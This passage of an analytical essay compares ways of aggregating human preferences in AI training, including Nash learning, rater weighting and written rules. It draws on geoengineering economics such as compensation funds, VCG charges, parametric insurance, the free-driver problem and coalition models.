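In Nash learning from human feedback, the company trains a model to predict which of two answers a random rater would pick, rather than to score each answer. It then has the language model compete against copies of itself. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, at which no other way of answering would win more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the result is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that can choose at random between options. The method also has the lowest distortion in the table above, even with the penalty for changing the model's behaviour.

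If one answer beats every other answer by majority vote, the lottery always picks it. In the three-region example, that answer is 5, with or without the extra answer at 0. In the colour test, the method chose blue whether or not green was available.

When majority preferences form a cycle, the maximal lottery chooses at random. In the earlier cycle, where majorities preferred 2 to 5, 5 to 9 and 9 to 2, it gives 2 with a probability of 60 per cent, 5 with 10 per cent and 9 with 30 per cent. Like drawing lots for each request, this would be a poor safeguard for dangerous research. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows, but the proof concerns general preferences. Single-peaked preferences on one scale would still prevent cycles.

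### Keeping a spread of views

If 51 per cent of raters prefer one of two answers and the penalty for changing the model is negligible, both RLHF and Nash learning train the model to give that answer every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that gives each answer a probability closer to the share of people who like it best. Comparisons between answers limit what these shares can be but don't reveal them exactly. For example, if 70 per cent of people prefer some rival to an answer, that answer can be the favourite of at most 30 per cent.

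Another option is to show the user several answers. Nash learning guarantees a win rate of only one half against any rival. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that offering *n* well-chosen answers can raise that guarantee to *n*/(*n* + 1), or three quarters with three answers. Both ideas suit family advice much better than a common floor.

A reward model can also record disagreement without acting on it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to output a range of possible scores for each answer. They calculated *r*², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. The rest comes from hidden differences in how raters judged them. *r*² was 0.89 for raters told to pick the more helpful answer, 0.77 for raters told to pick the less harmful one, and 0.53 for both sets combined. A company can therefore treat a low *r*² as a sign that it is averaging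 the preferences of people who apply different standards.

### How hiring sets the weights

In pooled training, a region's weight is its share of the comparisons. If raters compare only the answers at 2, 5 and 9, the winner moves from 5 to 2 as soon as region A supplies more than half of the comparisons. A contractor might hire raters in region A simply because wages are low there.

Rater pools vary widely in the countries they draw from. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, a vendor recruited 56 per cent of the annotators in India, 24 per cent in Nigeria and the rest in Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. They weren't judging values, but a company that used the same pool to judge values would give Europe and North America no weight. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), 61 people compared answers to moral problems, and 82 per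 cent of them came from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. Neither pool represents its countries well. Most of the technical annotators for *OSWorld-Pro*, for instance, had engineering degrees.

*Rejected Dialects* (2025) points out that little is known about who rates the answers in most datasets. Outsiders can therefore rarely check the weights. Data cleaning can change the weights again. Many companies collect several ratings of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. A region with 20 per cent of the raters then has no influence wherever the others agree. This step also replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority votes they win. In the example with four answers, this would move the winner from 2 back to 5.

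Who is recruited as a rater doesn't always matter much. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose actions in everyday situations, and different demographic groups favoured particular traits about equally often. But groups with the same average can still disagree about individual cases. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that the mix of raters, the rating scale and the handling of disagreement can all change a model's behaviour. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) audited several reward models and found that the American groups whose opinions they matched best were largely the same. Switching to another company's reward model may therefore do little for a group whose opinions the first one matched poorly.

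### When written rules override the ratings

A company's written rules can affect training in several ways. The weakest is to put a rule in the raters' instructions, because their choices are then averaged with everyone else's. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harm-avoiding raters' choices scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7 per cent of the prompts. Adding the choices of raters who judged helpfulness raised this to 25 per cent. Ranking answers by the low end of their range of scores cut it to 13 per cent, but made the model slightly less accurate about helpfulness.

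A company can also have a model grade answers against written principles, as Anthropic does with its constitution. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle as a voter. If training combines these votes in the usual way, an answer can score higher than one that is more helpful and less toxic. The paper proposes to fix this by choosing the comparison data more carefully.

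A rule reliably overrides the ratings only if it is a limit outside the score, for example by rejecting forbidden answers before the reward model ranks the rest. If a rule forbids settings above 4, the system can't choose 5 or 9 however many raters prefer them. *Position* (2026) argues that such a limit should come first, and accepts that this excludes a vast range of actual human preferences. Someone still has to choose between preferences when two rules conflict.

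### Checks a reviewer can run

A reviewer with access to the training data and the reward model can learn a lot from a few tests:

- Count comparisons by region and subject, since a few busy raters can outweigh many others. Then retrain the reward model with population weights and list the requests where the top answer changes.
- Measure how well the reward model predicts each region's choices on comparisons left out of training. A result below 50 per cent means it usually ranks answers against that region's wishes.
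- Find pairs on which raters from every region agree, and check that the preferred answer scores higher.
- Add an answer nobody wants, or ten rewordings of an existing one, and collect the extra ratings. If retraining changes the order of the other answers, the choice of answers is affecting the result.
- Put the same contested requests to the model before training on ratings, after it, and after any training on written rules. This shows which stage settled the matter.

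The reviewer can identify the rule itself by repeating the colour test on a copy of the model. Each rule should produce a different pattern of answers when the penalty for changing the model is small. The last row assumes that each step down a person's ranking is an equal loss to them.

| Training method | Red and blue only | Green added |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF on individual ratings | Blue | Red |
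| RLHF on majority labels | Blue | Blue |
| Nash learning | Blue | Blue |
| Proportional to first choices | 60% blue, 40% red | 60% blue, 40% red |
| Worst-off group first | Half each | One third blue, two thirds red |

Majority labels and Nash learning give the same results here, but they differ when the groups' preferences form a cycle. With three equally large groups in such a cycle, Nash learning chooses each colour about a third of the time, as it did in Maura-Rivero and colleagues' test. Their RLHF model chose green every time, though red or blue would have been just as good. The reviewer should use the company's own method of choosing pairs and cleaning labels, because changing either can change which rule the system follows.

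## Compensating regions that lose

Whichever rule the regions use to choose a shared setting, some end up far from their ideal. The regions that gain could offer them side payments to accept the setting.

### Gains that could pay for losses

Suppose the three regions use the median, 5, and are considering a move to 4.45, which has the lowest total loss. After weighting by population, A's gain would be 1.35, B's loss 0.11 and C's loss 0.94. A could compensate B and C in full and still be 0.30 better off.

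Economists call this a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, meaning that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. It becomes a Pareto improvement only if A compensates C. A company that moves the setting to 4.45 to reduce the total loss, without arranging compensation, makes C worse off for A's benefit.

The margin is also small. If administration took up a quarter of A's spending, A would have to spend 1.40 to deliver 1.05 to the others, and the deal would no longer be worth making.

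In some cases the winners don't gain enough to compensate the losers. Rickels and colleagues built coalitions for solar geoengineering by adding groups of countries in order of how much cooling they wanted. Only the coalition of all countries raised world GDP. Smaller coalitions chose so much cooling that the rest of the world lost more than the members gained.

### A fund for countries that could go further alone

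Bakalova and Belaia (2023), in *Stability of Efficient International Agreements on Solar Geoengineering*, worked out which payments could hold an agreement on cooling together. As in the three-region example, a country's damage grows with the squared distance from its ideal. In the main version of their model, cooling costs nothing and no country can cancel another's. The countries play a game in three stages:

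1. Each country decides whether to join the agreement.
2. Members decide how much to pay into a fund.
3. Members choose the level that minimizes their total damage, which is the average of their ideals. Each member that wants more cooling receives at least what it would gain by adding that cooling itself. If the fund is too small for this, members get their money back and the agreement collapses.

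The payments go from countries that want less cooling to countries that want more, even though too much cooling harms the payers. A country that wants more cooling can add it and the others can't take it away, so only the countries that want more need a reason to hold back.

In an example with seven countries, whose ideal levels run from 1 to 7, the countries agree on 4. The countries that want 5, 6 and 7 would gain 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 if each could move the level to its own ideal, so the fund needs at least 14. If the agreement collapsed, the country that wants 7 would set the level there, and the four countries that want 4 or less would lose a combined 72. Any total between 14 and 72 therefore works, and the exact figure depends on who bargains better.

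Bakalova and Belaia prove that such a range always exists with squared distances. To see why, let *m* be the agreed level, *h* the highest ideal, and *k* the ideal of a country that wants no more than *m*.

1. If the level rose from *m* to *h*, this country's damage would rise by (h − m)² + 2(h − m)(m − k).
2. For all such countries together, the increase is at least 2(h − m) times their combined distance below *m*.
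3. Because *m* is an average, this distance equals the combined distance of the keener countries above *m*.
4. No country is more than h − m above it. The increase is therefore at least twice the sum of the keener countries' squared distances, which is the smallest fund that would satisfy them.

The payers thus stand to gain at least twice what they need to pay.

In the three-region example, suppose C could impose a setting of 9 on everyone, perhaps by releasing a model that anybody can download. C would need at least 4.14 in compensation to accept a setting of 4.45 instead. The lower setting would gain A 19.35 and B 5.49, and their combined gain of 24.84 would easily cover C's compensation. If B could also raise the setting by itself, B would need 0.11 in compensation too, because 4.45 is slightly below its ideal.

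Bakalova and Belaia also tried the model on 19 countries with large stakes, using estimates from the thermostat studies. Without an agreement, Venezuela would set the level at 8.39 watts per square metre. The best shared level was 3.84 when they weighted countries equally and 3.37 when they weighted them by an index of national power. In the power-weighted version, the countries paying would include the United States, China, Japan, Russia and Canada, and those receiving money would include India, Nigeria and Bangladesh. Most of the money would go from richer countries to poorer ones, but Saudi Arabia would receive some too. Bakalova and Belaia suggest leaving out rich recipients and deterring them with tariffs or sanctions.

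The second stage of the game seems the weakest. A country will contribute if it expects the fund to fall short without it, but not if it expects the fund to fail anyway, and it would always prefer that others paid. Bakalova and Belaia acknowledge that payments replace the problem of excessive cooling with that of getting countries to contribute. Their model also leaves out uncertainty about the effects of cooling, which would make all these sums harder to agree on.

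### When no payment is needed

Payments become unnecessary if acting alone costs so much that the countries keen on cooling do better by sharing the expense with others than by leaving. They also become unnecessary if countries can cancel one another's cooling, although a contest between cooling and counter-cooling would waste resources and could be dangerous.

A ban can also hold without payments if any use of the technology, however small, does enough harm to everyone. In the example with seven countries, a ban has the lowest total damage once this fixed harm exceeds 16 per country (the square of the average ideal, 4). But the country that wants 7 would still use the technology unless the harm reached 49. If the harm is between 16 and 49, the other countries would have to pay those that still want to use the technology to respect the ban.

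The cost of training a leading AI model probably keeps most regions from imposing a permissive setting on the rest. Downloadable models weaken this protection, because removing the limits from an existing model costs far less than training a new one.

### Rewarding threats

The agreed setting can be 4.45 in every case and yet the payments can run in opposite directions, depending on what would happen without a deal:

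| Without a deal | Regions that need payment | Least they would accept | Most the others would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The setting stays at 5 | B and C | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| C imposes 9 | C | 4.14 | 24.84 |
| A imposes 2 | A | 2.70 | 8.70 |

Bakalova and Belaia draw on the Coase theorem from economics, which is roughly that parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome whoever has the right to decide. That right still determines who pays whom. In the second row, C receives money because it can endanger the others, and an equal split of the gains from the deal would give it 14.49. If the means to impose 9 cost C only 3 to build, it would be worth building them just to collect the payment.

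One remedy is for the regions to agree early that payments will cover only losses measured from the current setting of 5. C can then claim 0.94 and gains nothing by becoming more dangerous. This works only while C prefers the agreement to using its power, so the others may need a way to deter it from imposing 9.

Those paying compensation should also check whether a region would carry out its threat. Bakalova and Belaia treat cooling as free, but Rickels and colleagues estimate that many countries wouldn't find extra cooling worth its cost. Bakalova and Belaia's fund might therefore pay some of those countries. But many of the recipients in their model are hot, poor countries badly hurt by warming, so paying them looks more like giving aid than giving in to extortion. That defence of the payments would be weaker for a rich region with advanced AI laboratories.

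### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves charge

If payments depend on how much each region says it loses, every region has a reason to overstate its losses. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves charge, named after three economists, removes this incentive by making each region pay the cost that its participation puts on the others. For region C, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Leave C out. The best setting for A and B is 3.31, where their combined loss is 1.77.
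2. Put C back in. The setting rises to 4.45, and the combined loss of A and B rises to 2.81.
3. Charge C the difference, 1.04.

| Region | Best setting without it | Gain from taking part | Charge | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.45 | 6.23 | 2.21 | 4.02 |
| B | 4.15 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| C | 3.31 | 2.33 | 1.04 | 1.29 |

If C exaggerates its ideal as 10, its weighted loss still falls by 0.36, but its charge rises by 0.40, so C no longer gains from exaggerating. Under this rule, the mean is as safe from misreporting as the median and still accounts for how far each region is from the result.

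The charge doesn't compensate anyone. Region C ends up furthest from its ideal and has to pay as well. The regions can't divide the 3.30 they pay in total among themselves, because each would then have a reason to misreport to raise the others' charges, so the money would have to go to somebody outside the bargain.

Rickels and colleagues calculated each country's charge in 2050 and 2060. They measured the cost to others in lost GDP and included any change in the cost of the cooling itself. Every country whose participation changed the level gained more from taking part than it paid. Canada would gain a lot from taking part, because the others would choose even more cooling without it. But it would still lose from a policy it never wanted, and it would have to pay the charge as well. Rickels and colleagues think such a charge could help reveal what countries really want, which economic data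 may not show well.

They also warn that countries can collude. If the countries that benefit from warming all exaggerate their losses, they can reduce the efficient level of cooling to zero. Leaving out any one of them would then not change that level, so none of them would pay anything.

Countries can gain by colluding even when doing so doesn't remove the charge. Suppose region A consists of two equal countries that both want 2. If both report 0, the setting falls from 4.45 to 3.55, and each country's combined loss and charge falls from 1.74 to 1.36. Either country could do better still by secretly reporting 2, so the arrangement is fragile, but friendly governments might well stick to it.

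### Proving who caused the harm

The payments described so far depend on forecasts of each region's losses. Regions could instead pay for harm after it happens, but then it would be difficult to show what caused it.

Svoboda and Irvine (2014), in *Ethical and Technical Challenges in Compensating for Harm Due to Solar Radiation*, explain why it is hard to compensate for harm from geoengineering. Droughts would happen with or without it, and there is only one Earth, so nobody can repeat the experiment to see which droughts it caused. It would also be almost impossible to trace one person's skin cancer to ozone that the reflective particles had destroyed.

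A partial solution is to estimate how much more likely the harm became. The fraction of attributable risk is

1 − (probability without the cause) / (probability with it)

Researchers simulated the European climate with and without greenhouse gas emissions and found that the emissions had doubled the chance of a summer as hot as that of 2003. The fraction of the risk due to the emissions is then 1 − 1/2, or 50 per cent, and a court could make the polluter pay half the damage. The method requires very many simulations, because a rare event appears in only a few of them, and everyone has to trust the model.

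The same formula would work for an AI setting if anyone knew the probabilities. If a permissive setting raised the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic from 1 to 1.5 per cent, one third of the resulting risk would be attributable to the setting. But researchers have no model of the world's laboratories comparable to a climate model. Unlike with a drought, investigators might sometimes have better, direct evidence, because a company can keep records of what its system told a user. They would have no such records if the user had run a downloaded model on their own computer.

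It is also unclear who should pay. The usual answer is the polluter pays principle, under which whoever carries out the geoengineering compensates the people it harms. Svoboda and Irvine think this principle raises too many hard questions about who qualifies for compensation and how much they should get, while the philosopher Robert Garcia replies that it is simpler than they suppose. In *The Liability of Greenhouse Gas Emitters for Harm Due to Solar Geoengineering*, Willners (2026) argues that countries which emitted greenhouse gases but never deployed geoengineering may also owe compensation, because they helped create the situation. By similar reasoning, a company that built a dangerous AI system might owe compensation even if governments chose its settings.

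*Liability for Solar Geoengineering* (Horton, Parker and Keith, 2015) points to international rules that could serve as precedents, including the Space Liability Convention and the regime for oil spills. Under the convention, a country pays for damage that its spacecraft cause on the ground, even if it wasn't careless. After a tanker spill, the shipowner's insurance pays first, and funds financed by companies that receive oil can cover part of the rest. A similar fund for AI could collect money from every large developer. These precedents help in deciding who should pay, but they help much less in proving what caused a loss, because a fallen satellite or a leaking tanker is usually easy to identify.

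*Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* (2025) suggests that anyone who wants to geoengineer should admit beforehand that some people will lose, and promise to compensate those who can prove that geoengineering caused their losses. This would settle who is responsible, but the victims would still have to find the proof.

### Insurance that needs no proof

*Multilateral parametric climate risk insurance* (Horton and Keith, 2019) proposes using parametric insurance, which pays out when a measurement, such as rainfall or wind speed, passes an agreed threshold. Nobody has to show what caused the damage or measure it. At the time, 59 countries belonged to three such schemes in the Caribbean, Africa and the Pacific, and the Caribbean scheme paid out 61.4 million dollars in 2017.

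Under the proposal, countries that favour geoengineering would offer this insurance at a reduced price. A country that bought it would promise not to obstruct the project.

Suppose a country has a 10 per cent chance each year of a drought that would cost it 100 million dollars. A fair premium for insurance against the drought would be 10 million a year. The supporters of geoengineering believe it will cut the risk to 6 per cent, so they sell the insurance for 6 million a year. If they are right, they will break even on average. If the risk instead rises to 12 per cent, payouts will average 12 million a year and the supporters will lose an average of 6 million a year.

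The two sides don't need to agree on whether geoengineering is safe. A sceptical country gets insurance that it considers a bargain, and supporters have a financial reason not to be overconfident. Horton and Keith also expect price negotiations to turn vague disagreements about climate models into numbers.

The measurement may miss the damage, though. A farmer can lose a crop in a year when measured rainfall stays just above the threshold. The insurance also covers only the kinds of event it names, and some feared effects of geoengineering, such as a slower effort to cut emissions, are hard to measure.

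Nobody seems to have proposed an AI version, but regions that wanted a permissive setting could insure the others against epidemics or large cyberattacks, whether or not AI caused them. The premium would be harder to set, because there are few past events to learn from. A government might also hesitate to report an outbreak, or be too eager to declare one, depending on the terms of the insurance. And a severe enough epidemic could bankrupt the insurers and leave everybody without cover when they needed it.

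### Rich regions buying outcomes

Bargaining in money gives richer regions more influence. Suppose A and B would each pay 1 billion dollars to avoid one unit of weighted loss, but C is rich and would pay 10 billion. Starting from a setting of 4.45, C could pay the others to accept 7.38. A and B together would need about 12.2 billion dollars, and the change would be worth 36.1 billion to C. Every region would accept, but the total loss in the original units would rise from 6.95 to 15.50.

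A defender of the deal can say that A's government knows what it needs. If 10 billion dollars would build hospitals that save more people than the stricter setting would, refusing the money would be a mistake. This is a good argument if the money reaches the people who bear the risk. But a treasury can take the payment while the poorest citizens, who are least able to survive an epidemic, receive none of it.

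A region could reasonably insist that payments go to something that reduces the harm, such as outbreak detection, and that richer regions can't buy settings above an agreed maximum. Both conditions rule out some deals that would have been good for everyone. That loss seems acceptable when the setting controls how much the system helps with dangerous research, but not when it controls something like tone.

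### Values that people refuse to price

Horton and Keith distinguish objections based on interests from those based on values. Enough insurance may satisfy a country that fears geoengineering will disrupt its monsoon. But making geoengineering slower or cheaper would not resolve a moral objection, such as the belief that humans have no business altering the sky.

They expect most governments to object on grounds of interest, because interests usually count for more in international politics. This may be too optimistic for AI, because many disputes over AI settings are about religion, sex or history, where offering money could itself cause offence.

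Svoboda and Irvine also doubt that money can make up for some harms, such as a death or the loss of a culture. In a later *Response to Commentaries*, they accepted that their critics had found ways to reduce some of the uncertainty around compensation. But better evidence about what caused a harm doesn't help if no sum would be adequate.

It may be easier to compensate people for a risk than for the harm itself. People who accept slightly dangerous jobs for higher pay have not agreed to be killed for money. Similarly, region A might accept a small extra risk of an epidemic in return for vaccines and hospital beds that lower its overall risk of death. This reasoning is much less persuasive if the extra risk is large or falls on people who had no say.

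### What regions could offer one another

There is little research on what regions would accept in exchange for an AI setting, so any comparison of the options is an inference.

A share of the company's revenue is the simplest payment, because the parties can divide it to match each region's loss. It also has all the problems of compensating people with money, including the risk that the money never reaches the people who lose.

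Computing power is more useful to some regions than to others. Region A may lack the electricity and specialists to do much with it. Region C could use it well, but it would be a poor way to compensate C for accepting limits on dangerous research, since C could use it to train a model without those limits.

Giving a region more access can reduce its loss directly. If region C mainly fears that a strict setting will delay medicines, the company could let approved laboratories there use a less restricted system under supervision. If this left C as well off as a setting of 7 would, its loss per head would fall from 20.7 to 4. The other regions would want a say in which laboratories qualify, because a leak would endanger them too.

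Regions can also trade influence over one setting for influence over another. Suppose a second setting determines how much an AI agent must disclose about whom it works for when it deals with people abroad. On both settings, A wants 2, B wants 5 and C wants 9. Region A cares three times as much about dangerous research as about disclosure, C cares three times as much about disclosure as about dangerous research, and B cares equally about both.

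| Research and disclosure | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 36 | 0 | 64 |
| 4 and 6 | 28 | 2 | 52 |

A and C both gain from the swap without any money changing hands, which makes such trades attractive where a cash offer would offend. But B loses, and A and C could outvote it because together they have 65 per cent of the people. Weighted by population, A and C gain 6.0 and B loses 0.7, so they could give B something and still come out ahead.

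Regions would have a reason to exaggerate how much they care about a subject to get more for conceding it. A trade can also fail years later if new evidence requires changing one of the settings. It would be wrong for two governments to trade away protections for a minority that neither of them represents.

### When regions expect different futures

The regions may disagree about facts as well as values. Region A may think a permissive system will probably cause a disaster, while Region C thinks this is unlikely. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that two parties with different beliefs can use the disagreement to reach a deal that both prefer.

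His example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this deal even though neither cares about the colour.

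Critch proved a general version. If no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, by their own beliefs, then the system must give each party's wishes a weight proportional to

(starting weight) × (probability the party gave to what the system has since observed)

The party that predicted better therefore gains influence over what the system aims for. If both parties had given the same probabilities, the weights would stay fixed and the result would be a weighted sum of their preferences, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Critch and Russell (2017) give a cleaner proof in *Servant of Many Masters* and show that no fixed weights can match the deal over the cake.

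Suppose two regions, A and C, start with equal weights and will fix the setting for the future in five years. A thinks a serious incident is 80 per cent likely in that time, and C thinks it is 20 per cent likely. With fixed weights they would choose 5.5, the midpoint between A's preferred setting of 2 and C's of 9, and each would have a loss of 12.25. Under Critch's rule, an incident moves A's weight to 80 per cent and the setting to 3.4. If there is no incident, C's weight becomes 80 per cent and the setting 7.6. By its own beliefs, each region expects a loss of only 0.8 × 1.96 + 0.2 × 31.36 = 7.84.

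The regions can't both be right, though. Whatever happens, one has a loss of 1.96 and the other a loss of 31.36, for a total of 33.32, compared with 24.5 under the simple compromise. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that an agreement based on conflicting beliefs deserves less respect than an ordinary trade based on different tastes, because at least one of the beliefs may be wrong, while tastes can't be. They propose counting a deal as an improvement only if everyone would gain under some single set of beliefs.

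The deal between A and C fails this test, because A gains only if the chance of an incident is above 65 per cent and C gains only if it is below 35 per cent. Discounted insurance for geoengineering can pass. If both sides put the risk of drought at 8 per cent, the buyer still gets cheap cover, and the supporters may think the right to go ahead is worth the $2 million a year it costs them.

A better reason to change the setting after an incident is that everyone has learned something about the danger. If C sees the incident and now wants 6 instead of 9, a rule based on current preferences will lower the setting without any bet. Critch's rule also rewards the better predictor even when the prediction is irrelevant to what anyone should do, as with the colour of the cake.

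The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and has already taken it into account. In practice, C might have evidence that A has never seen, and A should then ask for it before betting. Regions could also lie about their beliefs or about how well they would do without a deal. The theorem doesn't determine which starting weights are fair. Critch points out that a system that ignored one party completely would still meet the theorem's condition.

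Critch hopes that better deals will persuade rival countries to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. But these deals are attractive at the start because they include a bet, and the party that loses the bet suffers later. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the parties are still willing to honour them once the outcome is known. After an incident, region C would have a fifth of the influence and a setting of 3.4, so it might do better by leaving and running its own system.

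## Keeping an agreement when a region can act alone

A region can abandon an agreement if acting alone gets it something better. In the three-region example, A and B may vote for a setting of 5 and even offer C money to accept it. But C can end the agreement whenever it wants if it is able to release a more permissive model that people everywhere can use.

### The free-driver problem

*International Climate Agreements under The Threat of Solar Geoengineering* (McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "free driver" to Wagner and Weitzman (2012). "Free" exaggerates how cheap solar geoengineering is, and "driver" means that one country can steer the temperature for everyone. The free-driver problem arises when an action costs little, affects everyone and is hard for others to undo.

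Suppose each of the three regions can freely raise the setting but can't lower it, and that it starts at 0. A raises it to 2, B raises it to 5, and C raises it to 9. If C goes first, the others leave it at 9. Either way, the total loss is 27.65, about four times the 6.95 under the best shared setting. The setting would still end at 9 even if C had only 1 per cent of the people.

A free driver is the party that wants the most action and can take it alone, so the world ends up doing too much. Cutting emissions creates the opposite problem, because each country would like the others to bear the expense and the world does too little. Weitzman's three-quarters vote and Bakalova and Belaia's compensation fund are two ways of getting the free driver to hold back.

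Another way is to make that party want less. McEvoy and colleagues assume that a country wants less solar geoengineering when the world cuts more emissions. This gives other countries an extra reason to join an emissions agreement, because their cuts also restrain the free driver. If this incentive is strong enough, the threat of geoengineering leads more countries to join and to cut more. Something similar might work for an AI system. If C wants 9 mainly because it hopes for new medicines, the others could promise its patients early access to drugs developed elsewhere. If that lowered C's ideal to 7, the total loss from letting C decide would fall from 27.65 to 12.65.

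Few countries could be free drivers. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) considered a fast deployment that would cool the planet by 1 °C by mid-century. It would need about a hundred or more special aircraft, which don't exist yet. About ten states, including India and Brazil, could develop them, but only the United States and China are powerful enough to go ahead against strong opposition. So India might want more cooling and be able to afford it, but still not get it. Smaller or slower deployments may be open to more countries.

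### Small coalitions and a coalition of everyone

Several countries can act together when none is strong enough alone. Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2013), in *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, modelled this as a game over a single global level of geoengineering. In their model, a coalition is powerful enough to deploy geoengineering if it has at least half of the world's population or GDP. Its members then choose the level that suits them best on average. Each new member would pull that level towards its own ideal, so outsiders want to join, but existing members do best with the smallest coalition that is still powerful enough.

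The three regions show how this works and where it can fail. A and B together have 80 per cent of the people and would choose 3.31. Letting C in would move the setting to 4.45 and raise A and B's combined weighted loss by 1.04. Only A would be worse off, with its loss per head rising from 1.7 to 6.0. B's would fall from 2.9 to 0.3, because C would move the setting towards B's ideal. B would therefore want C in the coalition as an ally against A.

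Two assumptions limit the 2013 result. Ricke and colleagues assumed that every country wants its present climate, so the countries' ideals were close together and members gained little by excluding others. They also assumed that non-members can't deploy geoengineering. McEvoy and colleagues point out that this avoids the free-driver problem altogether. Caldeira, quoted in the Carnegie Institution for Science's *Geoengineering by coalition* (2013), thought such coalitions should stay open to anyone who wants a voice, whatever the incentives.

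Rickels and colleagues expect a much larger coalition. In their study, world GDP rose only when the coalition included all countries, and they think a level of cooling that makes the world poorer is unlikely to survive opposition. Countries that dislike cooling also have a strong reason to join, since staying out would leave the decision to those who want more of it.

Even countries with a mild interest in cooling have a reason to stay in a coalition. In 2060, 117 countries would want more cooling but wouldn't pay for it alone. A coalition of these countries, the countries that want cooling most, and the countries that lose from any cooling would choose a level very close to the efficient one. If the 117 left to save money, the remaining members would choose no cooling at all.

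The weak point is the assumption that countries harmed by a coalition could stop it. That is plausible if those countries include the United States or China, but much less so if both are in the coalition. Rickels and colleagues also didn't model how a coalition would form.

In *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues considered groups of up to four large countries that included at least one of the United States, China, India and Brazil. There are 438,204 such groups, so the researchers took a representative sample and analysed 1,833 scenarios. When a group could choose where to inject the particles, those whose population was centred between the equator and 15 degrees north did best, keeping economic losses no higher than in a world that limits warming to 1.5 °C without geoengineering. Groups with two or more of the four powers also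 tended to improve welfare, except when the pair was the United States and China.

So a small coalition can do nearly as well as a global one if it has the right members. But these results are preliminary, and the researchers were still testing whether the best groups would last. A major power could leave and deploy geoengineering by itself, while a smaller member would lose access to it by leaving.

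### Countermeasures

Countries might also counteract another country's cooling by releasing warming gases, or chemicals that neutralize the reflective particles, although neither method exists yet. In *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019) asked whether this threat would make a free driver cooperate.

Their model has two countries. Each loses more the further the temperature is from its ideal, and more the more cooling or warming it carries out itself. With the values the researchers use for illustration, the loss to country *i* is

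(Tᵢ − T)² + ½gᵢ²

where *Tᵢ* is the temperature change it wants, *T* is the actual change and *gᵢ* is its own contribution. On average, the two countries want 2 °C of cooling.

Suppose one country wants 5 °C of cooling and another wants 1 °C of extra warming. If only cooling is possible, the first cools the planet by 3.3 °C, because more would cost too much. If the second can warm the planet, it does, and the first responds with more cooling. The first ends up producing 6.8 °C of cooling and the second 5.2 °C of warming, for a net cooling of 1.6 °C. Both are worse off than if only cooling were possible.

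The countries can avoid this by signing one of two treaties. Under one they share the cooling and choose the level with the lowest total loss, and under the other they both abstain. Side payments aren't allowed, so each signs only if it prefers the treaty to the fight. This table gives the total loss for three levels of disagreement:

| Cooling the two countries want | Free driver | Cooling against warming | Joint cooling | Both abstain | Result when both can act |
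|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 1.5 °C | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 8.5 | Conflict |
| 3.5 and 0.5 °C | 7.4 | 14.5 | 5.4 | 12.5 | Joint cooling |
| 5 and −1 °C | 27.1 | 55.0 | 18.9 | 26.0 | Both abstain |

The smallest disagreement, in the first row, ends in conflict because the second country has no reason to sign a treaty and share the costs. It gets almost exactly the temperature it wants while the first country does nearly all the work. In the other rows the stakes are higher, and both countries prefer a treaty.

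Countermeasures achieve little in this example. In the first row, they replace a free driver with a slightly worse conflict. The countries in the second row would have cooperated anyway, and those in the last reduce their total loss only from 27.1 to 26.0. That last result depends on Heyen and colleagues' assumption that countries abstain from cooling when they prefer either treaty to conflict but disagree about which treaty is better. If they chose joint cooling instead, the threat of countermeasures would cut the loss to 18.9.

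### A laboratory test

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues tested these predictions with 144 students in Bologna (*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, 2020). Students played in pairs, with each pair acting as a country, and each group of six pairs shared one global level. Two pairs wanted the level to be 2, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. Each pair started a round with 150 points, lost 4 for every unit it added, and lost 10 for every unit between the final level and its ideal. The instructions didn't mention the climate, and the pairs couldn't talk to one another.

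Total earnings would have been highest at a level of 6, but the level averaged 9.8 over 15 rounds. The pairs that wanted 10 did 86 per cent of the work. Total earnings were 82 per cent of the maximum.

In other groups, pairs could also pay to lower the level. The average level was then 5.97, almost exactly the best value, but earnings fell to 34 per cent of the maximum.

| Ideal level | Points per round, raising only | Points per round, raising and lowering |
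|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 33 |
| 6 | 109 | 67 |
| 10 | 115 | 23 |

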